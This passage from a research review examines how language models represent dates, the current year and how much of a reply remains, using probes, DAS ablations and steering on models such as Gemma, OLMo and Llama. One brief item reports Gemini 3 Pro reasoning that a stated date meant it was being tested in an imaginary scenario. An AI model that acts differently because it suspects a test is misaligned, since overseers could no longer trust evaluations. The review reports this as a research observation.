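After the removal, none of Gemma 2 2B's answers began with a whole number, and its loss rose by about 69 nats. If the model had only lost the date information and given equal probability to each of its roughly 256,000 tokens, its loss would have been about 12.5 nats. The removal must therefore have pushed the model firmly towards wrong outputs, which is more than deleting a date should do.

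Part of the damage may involve the form of the question. At layer 1, the features closest to the DAS subspace respond to "is" and other forms of "to be". The subspace also accounted for 11.3% of the activation's squared length at the final "is" of a prompt, compared with about 5% at the names of months.

Fadnavis and colleagues tested whether the removal damages the model in general by repeating it on 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar. Accuracy stayed at 100% on additions and number sequences. It fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about taking items away, perhaps because these also involve subtraction. In a separate test, the removal changed the model's most likely next token for 3 of 20 ordinary sentences and for none of the 20 arithmetic prompts or 20 trivia questions.

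These controls make it unlikely that the model lost its general ability to use language or numbers. But none of the control prompts involved dates, so they cannot show whether the removal destroyed the date information, the subtraction, or the ability to recognize this type of question. On date questions with a different wording, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%, so the effect depends partly on the wording.

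An interchange intervention would be more informative. If the DAS subspace carries the dates, copying its activations from a question about March 15th and July 22nd into one about March 15th and June 22nd should change the answer from 99 days to 129. The paper reports no such intervention within a model.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends to more capable models. All four models got about half or more of the questions wrong, even in the standard wording. On questions based on patient notes and medical case reports, Gemma 2 2B came within 20% of the right number of days only 3% to 4% of the time. A stronger model might calculate durations differently, or write out the intermediate steps and read them back as text. Fadnavis and colleagues say the gap between probe and computation widens in larger models, but they measure it by dividing the damage from removing the DAS subspace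 by the damage from removing random directions. This ratio grows mainly because removing random directions does almost no damage in wider networks.

### What this means for steering the date

A probe can keep predicting the right date even when the model's computation has shifted. A bigger problem for an experiment on perceived time is that a steering vector taken from a probe may change the probe's prediction without changing the date the model reasons with. Moving an activation along the probe's direction always changes the probe's prediction, whatever the later layers do, so an experimenter can't use the same probe to confirm that the edit worked. A better check would be to ask the model a question whose answer depends on the date, such as how many days remain until a deadline.

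Some probes find directions that models use. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on additions to predict waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which together identify the sum. Steering along these directions changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted, although the training included only additions. The edits had to be ten times the natural size of the waves, which the researchers take as a sign that these directions may not fully control the answer.

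*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar success with a probe for whether an answer is correct. Steering along the learned direction had effects of 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points across six models. The paper details the controls for one model, in which random directions and directions at right angles to the probe's had almost no effect.

The directions that control an answer also don't have to be nearly at right angles to those that reveal it. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of arithmetic, compares DAS subspaces with the directions a model uses to output digits. For written additions, the overlap was about 42 times what random subspaces would give. Subspaces built from the directions of greatest variance, without any search for causal effects, also overlapped about 23 times more than random ones. Random subspaces are therefore an easy baseline to beat, yet the date probe did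 not beat it.

Some of these differences may arise because the probes read different quantities at different points in the network. The probes in Feucht and colleagues' study read the sum itself, at the token and layer where the model computes it. The date probe read a single day of the year near the start of the network, before the model had worked out any duration. To steer an agent's sense of time remaining, it may therefore be better to look for directions at the point where the agent compares the current date with its deadline.

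In Gemma 2 2B, removing the differences between the average activations for each date lowered the score by 18.5 points, while removing the probe's directions lowered it by only 0.6. Subtracting average activations may therefore produce a more effective steering vector than copying a probe's weights.

Even then, one vector may not be enough. Removing any single direction of the DAS subspace raised the loss by at most 0.51, while removing all four raised it by about 69. Pushing activations along as many as 100 features close to the subspace had almost no effect. If the model's working date is similarly spread over several directions, an experimenter may have to replace its coordinates along all of them at once.

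## Does a model hold one internal value for the current year?

The small open models that researchers have examined most closely probably don't hold one internal value for the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year a model treats as current in two ways, from the verb tenses it uses and from its answers to direct questions. They could change either year while barely changing the other, even though both fall within a year of the end of the training data in chat models. Anyone who wants to steer an agent's sense of the date would therefore have to choose which year to change, and the researchers did not test which of them, if either, a model uses to plan.

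### Two measures of the current year

To find the associative current year, the researchers give a model the prompt "In [year] there" for a range of years. They compare the total probability of "was" and "were" with the total for "is", "are" and "will".

Suppose a model gives the past verbs a probability of 55% and the present and future verbs 38% after "In 2022 there", but 41% and 52% after "In 2023 there". If the past verbs were also more likely for every earlier year, the model's associative year is 2023, the first year for which the present and future verbs are more likely. Present and future verbs are counted together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average in each of the 13 models tested, so ignoring other words excludes little of the probability.

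To calculate the declarative current year, the researchers give the model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and take its most likely answer to each. They then average the ten answers and round the result. If nine answers are 2023 and one is 2013, the declarative year is 2022, even though none of the answers was 2022.

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, get unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is" as prompts. Some of these prompts may not show what year the model thinks it is. A model could sensibly continue "Write a story. Story: The year is" with 1845, so disagreement among a base model's answers may partly come from the prompts.

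### Where the two years come from

A model acquires its associative year in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end of the pretraining data by 0.85 years on average. It was correct for four models, too early for eight and a year late for one. An older method, which looks for the month whose documents a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the associative year's average error from 0.85 to 0.75 years, but OLMo2-7B then placed the present in January 2029, five years after its data ended.

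The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so the researchers could look there for the source of the associative year. Pretraining used a large web collection in the first stage and a smaller, more carefully chosen collection in the second. After the second stage, the associative year had risen from 2021 to 2023 in the model with 1 billion parameters and from 2022 to 2024 in the one with 7 billion. The researchers then counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the same data. The counts alone gave an associative year of 2020 for the web collection and 2024 for the smaller one.

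A table of word counts therefore also has an associative current year, though nobody would say it has a belief about the present. The tense pattern also appeared in sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019". But the probability of both the past-tense and present-tense versions rose as the year approached the end of the data, then dropped sharply. Part of that pattern must reflect how often texts mention each year.

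The declarative year comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model on example conversations. Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned a probability of about 6% to the year it gave. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time and assigned that year a probability of about 60%.

To find out what fine-tuning contributed, the researchers repeated it with altered data. In one version, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more. The model still gave the same year each time, but that year was 2021, with a probability of only 19%. In other versions, they added a constant to every four-digit number. When they added 200, the model gave the year as 2223. Fine-tuning thus teaches the model to answer consistently, and the years in the fine-tuning data largely determine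 the answer.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to doubt the date it reads. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) examines "date confusion", in which a Gemini model doubts that the year is 2026. The team trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on responses to 10,000 prompts. The doubts appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when models from other companies had. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the available responses mentioned a date. Replacing only Gemini's responses to those prompts removed the doubts, while leaving those prompts out of training had almost no effect.

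A model's knowledge of world events gives another estimate of the present, but a poor one. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. In 4% of cases, the base models gave the answer that was correct as of the end of their training data, and in 81% they gave a real but older one. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the time. *Set the Clock* (2024) had already shown that models tend to answer from older knowledge even when their training data is recent. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), some models have several partial cutoffs, possibly from different stages of training.

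### The direction at the year token

Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the part of OLMo2-7B's activations that controls verb tense. They found that a single direction was enough, at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. When they copied the activation's position along this direction from a prompt about 2040 into one about 1960, the model's verb changed from past to present or future.

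This direction represents the year named in the prompt, or the tense that suits it, rather than the year the model takes to be the present. The researchers looked for a year that determines a tense, and their hypothesis included no separate variable for the current year. Pushing an activation along the direction could make the model treat 1960 like 2040, but it would not move the boundary between past and future. An experimenter who mistook the direction for the model's sense of the current year would actually be changing how the model represents dates in the text. The boundary may not exist as an activation, because the weights that link years to tenses could be enough to produce it.

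The direction also responds to numbers that are not dates. The researchers copied values from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" into prompts about years. At layer 4, the model always chose the tense that would fit the number if it were a year. The success rate fell to 91% at layer 8, 72% at layer 16 and 35% at layer 22, compared with 14% for a random direction. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the direction becomes specific to dates in later layers. That is probably part of the explanation, but success also fell from 74% to 39% over the same layers when they wrote the prompt in capitals. The direction may transfer less well to unfamiliar prompts at later layers.

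Li and colleagues found a similar progression when they probed other models. Early layers mainly encoded years by their numerical size, and deeper layers had a representation centred on a reference year. Both representations remained in the Llama models, but the numerical one became much weaker in the Qwen models. Steering a year in the early layers is therefore more likely to change other numbers too.

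The researchers found no consistent pathway for the declarative year. They switched off the attention or feed-forward output at one token, over five layers at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the first part of the year, such as "202". They tried four forms of the request, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", with ten versions of each. The tokens and layers that mattered were similar within each form but differed between forms. The most influential token was often the first in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token regardless of its content, so its influence is weak evidence about how they handle dates.

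The same technique, applied to the associative task, consistently picked out early layers at the year and late layers at the final token. The two tasks do differ, but a shared pathway for the declarative year could still exist. "202" covers a whole decade, so the measurement could miss changes of a few years, and the paper reports no DAS search for this task.

### Changing one year without the other

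The most direct way to change a model's date is to put a new one in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the new one in 94.6% of the 351 cases, and the associative year in 1.7%. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so its few matches were all for years close to the end of the training data. In a version fine-tuned without such a system prompt, the declarative year matched 50.7% of the time and the associative year 1.4%.

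The researchers also tried the fine-tuning on shifted years described above, and two methods, ROME and MEMIT, that edit a small part of the model's weights. The ROME edit targeted the phrase "The current year is", and the MEMIT edit targeted the tenses that go with many different years. Each cell in the table gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to the stated year | Edit to tenses |
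|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
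| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

The weight edits are the best evidence that the two years are separate, since each edit moved the year it was meant to change to within six years of the target and left the other between 2020 and 2023. They don't show that the model stores a "now" for choosing tenses. MEMIT trained the model on the right tense for most of the years between the old date and the new one, so it may have changed the tense paired with each year separately.

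After shifted fine-tuning, the associative year matched the target exactly only for 2029. It came within a year of the target for 2041 and within eight years for 2058. The fine-tuning had little effect on tense when the target was in the past or 200 years ahead.

The associative year can be misleading because it records only the first point at which the probabilities of the two tenses cross. The researchers therefore also scored the model's tenses across all years from 1900 to 2250. For each year, they took −log p, where p is the probability of the tense that would be correct if the target year were the current year, and then averaged the results. A perfect model scores 0. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the two tenses equal probability scores about 0.69.

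The model fine-tuned towards 2058 had an associative year of 2050, only eight years from the target, but it scored 1.52, which means its tenses matched the target worse than equal probabilities would have. With a system prompt giving the year as 2223, the associative year was 2023, 200 years from the target, but the score was 0.38. A score that low is possible only if past verbs had, on average, more than half the probability for the years 2023 to 2222, so the model must have returned to the past tense for at least some years after the first crossing. The system prompt may therefore influence tense more than the 1.7% suggests.

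### Gemma and Qwen models

The 1.7% also comes from a single small model. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, without extra training. The table shows how often each measure exactly matched the year in the system prompt.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
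| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The best associative result, 53.3%, is far above 1.7%, but the same model stated the right year every time. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the tenses matched the system prompt more often than the answers did, so the declarative year isn't always easier to change than the associative year. The two measures differ in nearly all of these models, with no steady trend by size. The largest model has 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same holds in the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

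### Which year would a plan use?

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested short continuations and answers, not plans or agents. An agent with a report due on Friday might write "Today is Wednesday, so I have two days left", and would then be using a stated date, much as it does when it answers a question about the year. If it had to judge, without writing down today's date, whether a conference "in 2025" was over, it might rely more on the associations behind verb tense.

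A model might instead look up the date in its instructions each time it needs it. It would then have no stored value to steer, and an experimenter would have to change the activations at the tokens where the date appears.

Verb tense may be a poor measure of what a model believes the current date is. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo 2 models prompts that named an event without its year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models mostly produced past-tense verbs, even for events after the end of their training data. The associative year therefore seems to depend on a year appearing in the text, but an agent's plans often concern events with no stated year.

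Other judgments about time respond only partly to a stated date. In *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) changed the "now" in the prompt and asked four models to rate how similar events at different times were to the present. The ratings peaked around the new present, but the models adapted less well to more distant times. A model may also recall facts from after the stated date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking a model when the Tokyo Olympics were due to take place, as of 2019. The right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021 because its training data includes the postponement. An agent could state that the year is 2019 and still plan around the 2021 date.

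Agents sometimes act on an outdated year. In the forum thread *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor described an agent that kept adding "2024" to its web searches in May 2025. Its instructions contained no date, and telling it the date seemed to help. Including a date in the instructions is not always enough. *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters*, a 2026 fix to Hugging Face's chat-ui software, concerned an instruction not to use "today's year" for past events. Models treated it as a ban on the current year and filled in search dates from their training data. Neither case shows which internal year the agents used, because the associative and declarative years both default to roughly the end of training.

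A model can also read the date correctly without accepting it as real. In one example from *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the date but treated it as a sign that it was being tested with an imaginary scenario. It still usually reached a sensible answer. Asking an agent for the date would therefore not reveal whether it treats its deadline as part of an exercise.

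A change in behaviour after a change of date also doesn't show that the model has revised its belief about the current date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt, using dates throughout 2024. Scores on questions unrelated to the date moved by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 14 on mathematics. No dates were consistently better. Two models both scored above their own averages, or both below, on only 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. In one model, rewording the system prompt caused just as much variation in accuracy.

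Dates far from the present can disrupt a model's output more, but the size of the effect again doesn't follow the year. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, searched for disruptive dates and found one in the year 3846 that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. The Llama models often refused to answer when given such dates, and the refusals sometimes mentioned that the date was far from the December 2023 knowledge cutoff stated in the prompt. Yet when they fixed the day at 14 July and varied only the year, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered the model's score on that test by more than 5.2 points. The exact wording of the date mattered, so experiments that change the date need to try several days within the same year.

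The two weight edits could help test which year planning depends on. Researchers could apply each edit to a separate copy of an agent and give both copies a task in which the right plan depends on the year, such as choosing between conferences listed for 2027 and 2031. If only the edit to the stated year changed the choice, planning would seem to depend on the declarative year. If only the edit to tenses changed it, the associations learned in pretraining would seem to matter more. If neither did, the agent may be getting the year from somewhere else, such as its instructions. OLMo2-1B is probably too weak for this task, so researchers would first have to show that the edits also work in a larger model.

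## Does a model represent how much of its own work remains?

A language model's activations contain a rough estimate of how much of the current reply it still has to write. Pushing the activations along the direction a probe finds can make replies longer or shorter, but it is unclear whether the model normally uses this estimate. The best evidence that a model tracks a limited budget comes from a much smaller task, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out how many characters still fit on a line of text. None of this research concerns task deadlines, and no published study appears to have trained a probe on how much time or how many steps an agent has left under a limit set by someone else.

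### Predicting the length of a reply

Merzouk and colleagues define T as the number of tokens in a reply, including the special token that ends it. After t tokens, the remaining length is

r = T − t

They recorded the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven datasets and trained two linear probes that each read all layers at once. One probe predicts T from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The other predicts r from each token of the reply.

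The researchers compared the second probe with two baselines. The median baseline always guesses the median remaining length in the dataset. The exact countdown starts from the first probe's prediction of T and subtracts one for every token written. If that prediction is 200, the countdown is at about 150 after 50 tokens, even if the model has just found a mistake and started again. A probe that beats the countdown is probably picking up information the model added while writing.

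The table gives the average error, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Median | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to a number | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down from a number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
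| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across the three models, the probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of them. So the estimate usually improves as the model writes, although on some datasets a countdown from the start does just as well. Llama's replies to GSM8K questions average about 227 tokens, so an error of 36.6 tokens is about a sixth of a typical reply.

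Some of the error is unavoidable, because a model that samples its tokens at random can answer the same question at different lengths. When the researchers drew ten replies to each GSM8K question, the length of each reply differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The first probe, which uses only the prompt, was off by 42.3 tokens, so its predictions are fairly close to the best possible.

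But the probe succeeds partly by detecting the type of question. Always predicting the median gave an error of 58.7 tokens. A simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary, with no access to the model's activations, reduced the error to 50.5 tokens, which is about half of the probe's improvement over the median.

A model may be unable to report the estimate that a probe can read. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used small neural networks to predict the length of replies from the activations for the prompt. They then asked the models to estimate the length. The estimates from base models had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and those from most fine-tuned models were only slightly better. Asking a model how much it has left to write would therefore be a poor way to check whether an edit to its internal estimate of remaining length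 had worked.

### New datasets and the word "Wait"

A probe could score well by learning how long replies in one dataset tend to be. To test for this, Merzouk and colleagues checked whether each probe beat the median baseline on datasets it had not trained on. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the baseline in 29 of 44 cases, compared with 2 of 28 for probes trained on the two counting tasks. In both of those 2 cases, a probe trained on counting up was tested on counting down.

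The researchers suggest that a probe trained on counting tasks learns a shortcut. When a model counts to n, the length of its reply depends only on the n in the prompt, so the probe can rely on anything in the activations that varies with n. A probe trained on agents whose instructions state a limit of n steps could learn the same shortcut.

Probes trained on ordinary questions can also fail badly. The probe trained on Llama's long OpenThoughts replies was off by 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, much worse than guessing the median. To monitor an agent, it would be safer to train a probe on the kind of text the agent writes.

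Unlike a countdown, the probe's estimate of the tokens remaining can rise. It did so at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they begin to doubt an answer. This token appeared 55 times in 1,287 GSM8K replies from Qwen3-4B. The estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at these points, but fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other replies. "Wait" had the largest average rise of 7,938 kinds of token.

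The probe may simply have learned to raise its prediction whenever "Wait" appears, because the word tends to come before a lot of further text. In that case, the rise would not show that the model represents how much work remains. The estimates were also poor in the replies that contained "Wait". In the paper's example, the prediction rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained. If the estimate reflects the work ahead, it should rise more at a "Wait" that begins a long recalculation than at one that leads to a quick confirmation, but the paper does not make this comparison.

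### Making replies longer or shorter

To steer length, Merzouk and colleagues took the part of the probe's weights that applies to a single layer, w, and added

αw/‖w‖

to the residual stream at that layer, at every token. Dividing by ‖w‖, the length of w, means that the number α alone sets the size of the push. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and stopped any reply that reached 1,024 tokens. The table shows the average length of the replies.

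| Layer | α = −8 | α = −4 | No steering | α = +4 | α = +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

At layer 24, average reply length rises steadily from 155 to 283 tokens as the steering shifts from shorter towards longer replies, compared with 227 tokens without steering. The unsteered model still assigns the resulting text fairly high probability. Steering has less orderly effects at the other two layers. A small push towards longer replies shortens them at layer 8, and the same push at layer 16 makes two-thirds of replies reach the 1,024-token limit.

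The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing these results. They did not test random directions of the same size, so they cannot say how much of the effect is specific to the probe's direction. Steering along a random direction would be unlikely to shorten replies with one sign and lengthen them with the other as smoothly as this, but the control is easy to run. The researchers also did not measure whether the steered replies were still correct.

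A more basic problem is that steering can show that a direction affects the model's behavior, but not whether the model normally uses it. The researchers say that testing whether the unsteered model uses its estimate of the remaining work would require removing or replacing its natural activity along the direction.

A similar experiment suggests how length steering might work without the model estimating how many tokens remain. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering and mark its end with a special token. A linear probe on the activations just before the reasoning began predicted the length of the reasoning with a correlation of 0.84 in one model and above 0.8 in several others.

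They then averaged the activations for mathematics questions at each of five levels of difficulty and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the other four. The resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder questions. Adding the average of these vectors to the activations made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter, while the final answer stayed about the same length.

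The vector worked at least partly by changing the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. A model could therefore write more because that token has become less likely, without representing how many tokens remain. The vector also comes from the difference between hard and easy questions, so it may lengthen the reasoning by making the model treat a question as harder.

### Progress through a reasoning trace

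Other probes measure progress as a fraction, p = t/N, where t is the number of tokens generated so far and N is the total number in the piece of reasoning (the "trace"). Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to predict p from the last layer of two DeepSeek reasoning models as they solved mathematics problems. The linear probe predicted p as well as a small neural network did. The predicted progress often dropped when a model began to check its answer by another method, much as the estimate of remaining length rose at the word "Wait".

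Progress can be converted into remaining length. Since N = t/p,

r = t(1/p − 1)

If a model has written 1,000 tokens, a predicted progress of 80% means that 250 tokens remain, and 70% means that 429 remain. The same ten-point error matters far more early in a trace. After the same 1,000 tokens, 20% progress leaves 4,000 to go, and 10% leaves 9,000. A progress bar that looks reasonably accurate may therefore be a poor guide to how long a task will take when most of the work is still ahead.

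Progress probes also become less accurate on long traces. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained probes to identify the part from the activation at one token. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 35.9% of the time on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, but 21.2% on longer ones, which the researchers had left out of training. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller model, accuracy fell from 30.7% to 13.1%. Eisenstadt and colleagues reported low errors for both short and long traces, but they did not reserve the longest traces for testing.

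Much of a probe's accuracy may come from position alone. The probe could estimate how many tokens the model has written, compare that with the length of a typical trace, and score quite well without any information about the state of the argument. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a baseline that divides the number of tokens written by the average length for the dataset. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, the baseline was off by 18.5 percentage points and the best probe by 15.7. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, the baseline was off by 31.7 points and the best probe by 32.0.

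The amount of reasoning left at a given point is usually fairly definite, so the probes' errors are not mainly due to chance. When the researchers stopped traces partway through and had the model continue from the same point eight times, the fraction of the work completed at that point varied by only 2.7 percentage points on average for Qwen3-4B. They also trained models to write their progress as a percentage while reasoning, and even the best of these was off by 16.1 points on mathematics.

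Eisenstadt and colleagues also used their progress vector for steering. With a 512-token limit, adding the vector raised the number of MATH-500 problems the larger model solved from 36 to 100. With a 2,048-token limit, the number rose only from 278 to 284, so most of the benefit came from finishing before the cutoff. They conclude that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation.

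Their method gives limited support for that conclusion. They added the vector to the last layer, after all the attention layers, where little computation remains except converting the activation into next-token probabilities. The vector may therefore have made concluding phrases more likely directly, without changing any estimate of progress that the model uses.

*Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar signal in diffusion language models, which start from an entirely blank reply and fill it in over many steps. Shifting the activations towards a later stage made these models more confident, and shifting them towards an earlier stage made them less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect.

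### How a model finds the space left on a line

The clearest case of a model tracking a remaining budget is Claude 3.5 Haiku continuing text that has a maximum line width, such as old emails or source code. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out both how the model calculates the space left on a line and how it uses the result. The model receives tokens, which vary in length, so its input doesn't directly show how long a line is. Yet by the third line of a text, it predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability, for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

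In one of their examples, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. When the sentence calls for "tin" instead, the word fits and the model writes it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, which gives the number of characters used.
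2. At each line break, the model stores the width of the line that has just ended.
3. Later attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the characters used with the line width to estimate how many remain.
4. Near the end of the network, the model compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

The third step depends on how the model stores the two numbers. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The larger the dot product, the more the head draws on the earlier token. If the count i and the width k were each stored as a single number, their product ik would grow whenever either number grew, whether or not the line was nearly full.

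A curve solves this problem, and a circle is the simplest example. Place the count at the angle ωi and the width at the angle ωk, where ω sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. If the head rotates the count by a further angle ωε before taking the dot product, the result is

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

Over a suitable range of widths, this is largest when k − i = ε, meaning exactly ε characters remain. The head can therefore detect that a line is nearly full at any width in that range.

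The curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku are more complicated than circles, but the boundary heads rotate them in this way. Before the rotation, the vectors for the count and the width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Afterward, the vector for each count lines up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different values of ε.

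The researchers confirmed that the model uses the result. Ablating the two-dimensional subspace that holds the number of remaining characters made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the estimate with the average activation for a different number of remaining characters:

new activation = old activation − average for the true number + average for the chosen number

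This changed the probability of a line break, although the text stayed the same. A similar edit to the count of characters used also worked. The researchers made that edit at the last two tokens together, keeping their counts six characters apart as in the original text. Someone who edits an agent's sense of time may likewise have to edit it consistently across several tokens.

The model represents the character count along a curve that spans about six dimensions. Probes alone would have been misleading, because a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 after the second layer, which could have suggested that the count lies along a single direction. The team made little progress at first with probes and activation patching because, as they later realized, they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They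 found the right quantities by tracing which features contributed to a predicted line break.

An agent with a deadline has to do a similar calculation, subtracting the time used from the time allowed. It might store these two amounts separately and compare them only when it makes a decision. A probe for the hours remaining could then fail at most tokens, even if the agent handles its deadline well.

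Fixed-width text is common in training data, and even very small models learn to break lines. A model has had far less training in tracking the hours or actions left in a long task, however, so it may never have developed a comparable mechanism for that.

### Forecasts and deadlines

Remaining length is a forecast of how much more the model will write, which can differ from a deadline imposed from outside. For example, a model might be about to write 700 more tokens when its budget allows only 300. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* presents a method for making models reason within a limit, and it keeps these two quantities separate.

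In that 2025 paper, the method adjusts the probability of each possible next token. If L is the number of reasoning tokens still to come, b is the number that the budget still allows and y is a candidate for the next token, then

P(y | L ≤ b) ∝ P(y) × P(L ≤ b | y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(y) is the probability the model would assign to the token without a budget, and P(L ≤ b | y) is the chance that the reasoning will fit the budget if it continues with that token. The model forecasts L, and moving the deadline changes b. An experimenter who steers only the forecast may make an agent write less without changing its estimate of how much time it has.

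The remaining-length probes provide little evidence about whether a model notices that it is about to run out of room. Merzouk and colleagues left out every reply that reached the 1,024-token limit, because its natural length was unknown. For Llama-3.1-8B on OpenThoughts, this removed 37.5% of the training replies and 31% of the test replies.

Models often miss users' length limits. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute this to models lacking an internal representation of length. They trained models both to meet word limits and to count the words in their own replies, which raised scores on length-following tests by about 21 points on average. The best competing reinforcement learning method scored 4.6 points lower. Their explanation may be too strong, since probes can recover a rough estimate of length from ordinary models. A model could have such an estimate and still fail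 to compare it with the limit.

### Probes on agents

Existing probes on agents and long reasoning runs measure things other than remaining work. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained probes to tell successful runs from failing ones at each step of an agent's task. The probe in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) predicts whether a reasoning model will reach an answer at all. *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents in words how many more tokens they would need, which is a forecast of their own token use.

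A probe for externally set limits would need training runs with different limits. If every run had a limit of 40 actions, an agent that had taken 10 would always have 30 left, so a probe could perfectly predict the number remaining from the number already taken.

*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) used a probe to predict a quantity other than remaining work, which changes as an agent moves on from its initial plan in simulated household tasks. The number of steps alone predicted this quantity with an R² of 0.575, and the activations raised the R² to 0.847. Without the step-count comparison, the probe would have seemed to reveal more about the agent's internal state than it did.

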